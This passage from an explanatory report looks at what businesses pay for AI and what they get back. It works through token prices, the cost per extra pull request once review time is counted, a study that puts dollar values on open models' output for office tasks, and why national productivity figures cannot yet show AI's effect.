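Klarna published one figure on what happened after chats ended, a 25% fall in repeat enquiries. This suggests that the assistant solved more problems the first time. But customers who give up don't enquire again either, and nobody outside the company has compared the assistant with human agents on similar problems.

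### What firms spend on AI

The price of a token has fallen steeply. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, while the far more capable GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. Bills have still gone up because agents use many more tokens. Sending GPT-4 a 2,000-token question cost 6 cents. An agent that reads five million tokens during a task costs $10 at Sol's price.

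At the company with the target, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output rose only about 1.7 times, so the AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold. Jellyfish reports that AI for the heaviest users elsewhere now costs nearly as much as another employee. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a report in Fortune that one Meta employee used 281 billion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that could have cost more than $1.4 million, though the real bill was probably lower because model makers discount text that an agent sends repeatedly.

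Whether $856 a month is good value depends on how much of the output AI is responsible for. If AI raised output by 46%, the average developer would have submitted about 30 pull requests without it, and the other 14 cost $61 each in AI:

| Gain due to AI | Output without AI | Extra pull requests per month | AI cost of each extra one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 38.8 | 5.5 | $156 |
| 46% | 30.3 | 14.0 | $61 |
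| 72% | 25.8 | 18.5 | $46 |

The table uses the study's lowest estimate of the gain, its main estimate and a less cautious one. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month and submits 30 pull requests without AI, each one costs $500. The extra ones cost less than that, even at $156 each, but the company also has to review them, and an hour of another developer's time costs $94. At the main estimate, an hour of review costs more than the AI does, and the company benefits only if an extra pull request is worth at least $155, or about a third of what an ordinary one costs. Neither this study nor the Microsoft one links pull requests to revenue or profit, so we can't tell from them whether an extra one is worth that much.

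### What the output is worth

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) estimated the dollar value of work by five models that anyone can download, using 220 office tasks from the GDPval benchmark. It valued a model's work at the professional's time multiplied by the occupation's median wage if the work was at least as good as the professional's, and at zero otherwise. The best of the five, GLM 5.2, produced work worth an average of $74.19 per task, or $72.27 after subtracting the $1.92 cost of running the model.

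The calculation leaves out the cost of checking which outputs are good. An AI model judged them, and its judgments matched those of human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons. A buyer would need a person to read the work. At $40 an hour, the 109 minutes that GDPval's experts spent on each review would cost about $73, which would cancel the net value. If an ordinary user needed only half an hour, $52 of the net value would remain.

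Most professionals can use AI themselves, so an unaided professional is a weak comparison. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had AI, its net value per unit of energy fell by 70%. Energy use stayed the same, so net value per task also fell by 70%, to about $22, which 33 minutes of review at $40 an hour would use up. A manager whose staff already work with AI therefore gains much less by handing the whole task to a model.

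The study also shows that choosing a cheaper model can be a mistake. Gemma 4 31B used 77% less energy than GLM 5.2 and produced about 2.5 times as much net value per unit of energy. But its output was worth 44% less, so a buyer who switched to it would save at most $1.92 per task and lose about $33 worth of output. The smaller model makes sense for buyers who are short of electricity or computing power, or whose tasks it does equally well.

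All these values measure wages saved, not prices customers paid. A spreadsheet that took an expert three hours counts as three hours' wages even if nobody needed it. The scoring may also be too harsh, because a draft slightly worse than the expert's can still save hours of work.

### Why national figures don't settle the question

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This was at the low end of the growth rates of the previous two years, even though AI had improved greatly, but above the average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Neither comparison shows AI's effect, because we don't know what growth would have been without it.

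Even a valuable technology would be hard to see in one year's productivity growth. If people use AI in 20% of working hours, and it cuts the time for that work by 15% after checking and rework, the economy needs 3% fewer hours for the same output. Spread over three years, that adds about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, or a quarter of a point if people use AI in only 5% of working hours. Growth can easily vary by more than that from one year to the next, for reasons such as recessions or a shift of workers between industries.

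The way statisticians count output also hides some effects of AI and exaggerates others. If a consultancy sells twice as many AI-written market briefs, national output rises only if its clients produce more as a result, because statisticians subtract what one firm spends on another's services. But they count software as an investment, so an app adds to output when a firm pays for it, even if nobody uses it. A free answer from a chatbot adds nothing, however useful it is, and the time customers lose after a data leak isn't subtracted.

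Productivity across an economy can fall before it rises, as DORA found for teams, because employees who are learning to use AI or reorganising their work put in hours now for gains that may come later. Comparing industries that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late would be more informative than looking at the national total. But the comparison would have to account for early adopters, such as software companies, already having faster productivity growth before AI arrived.
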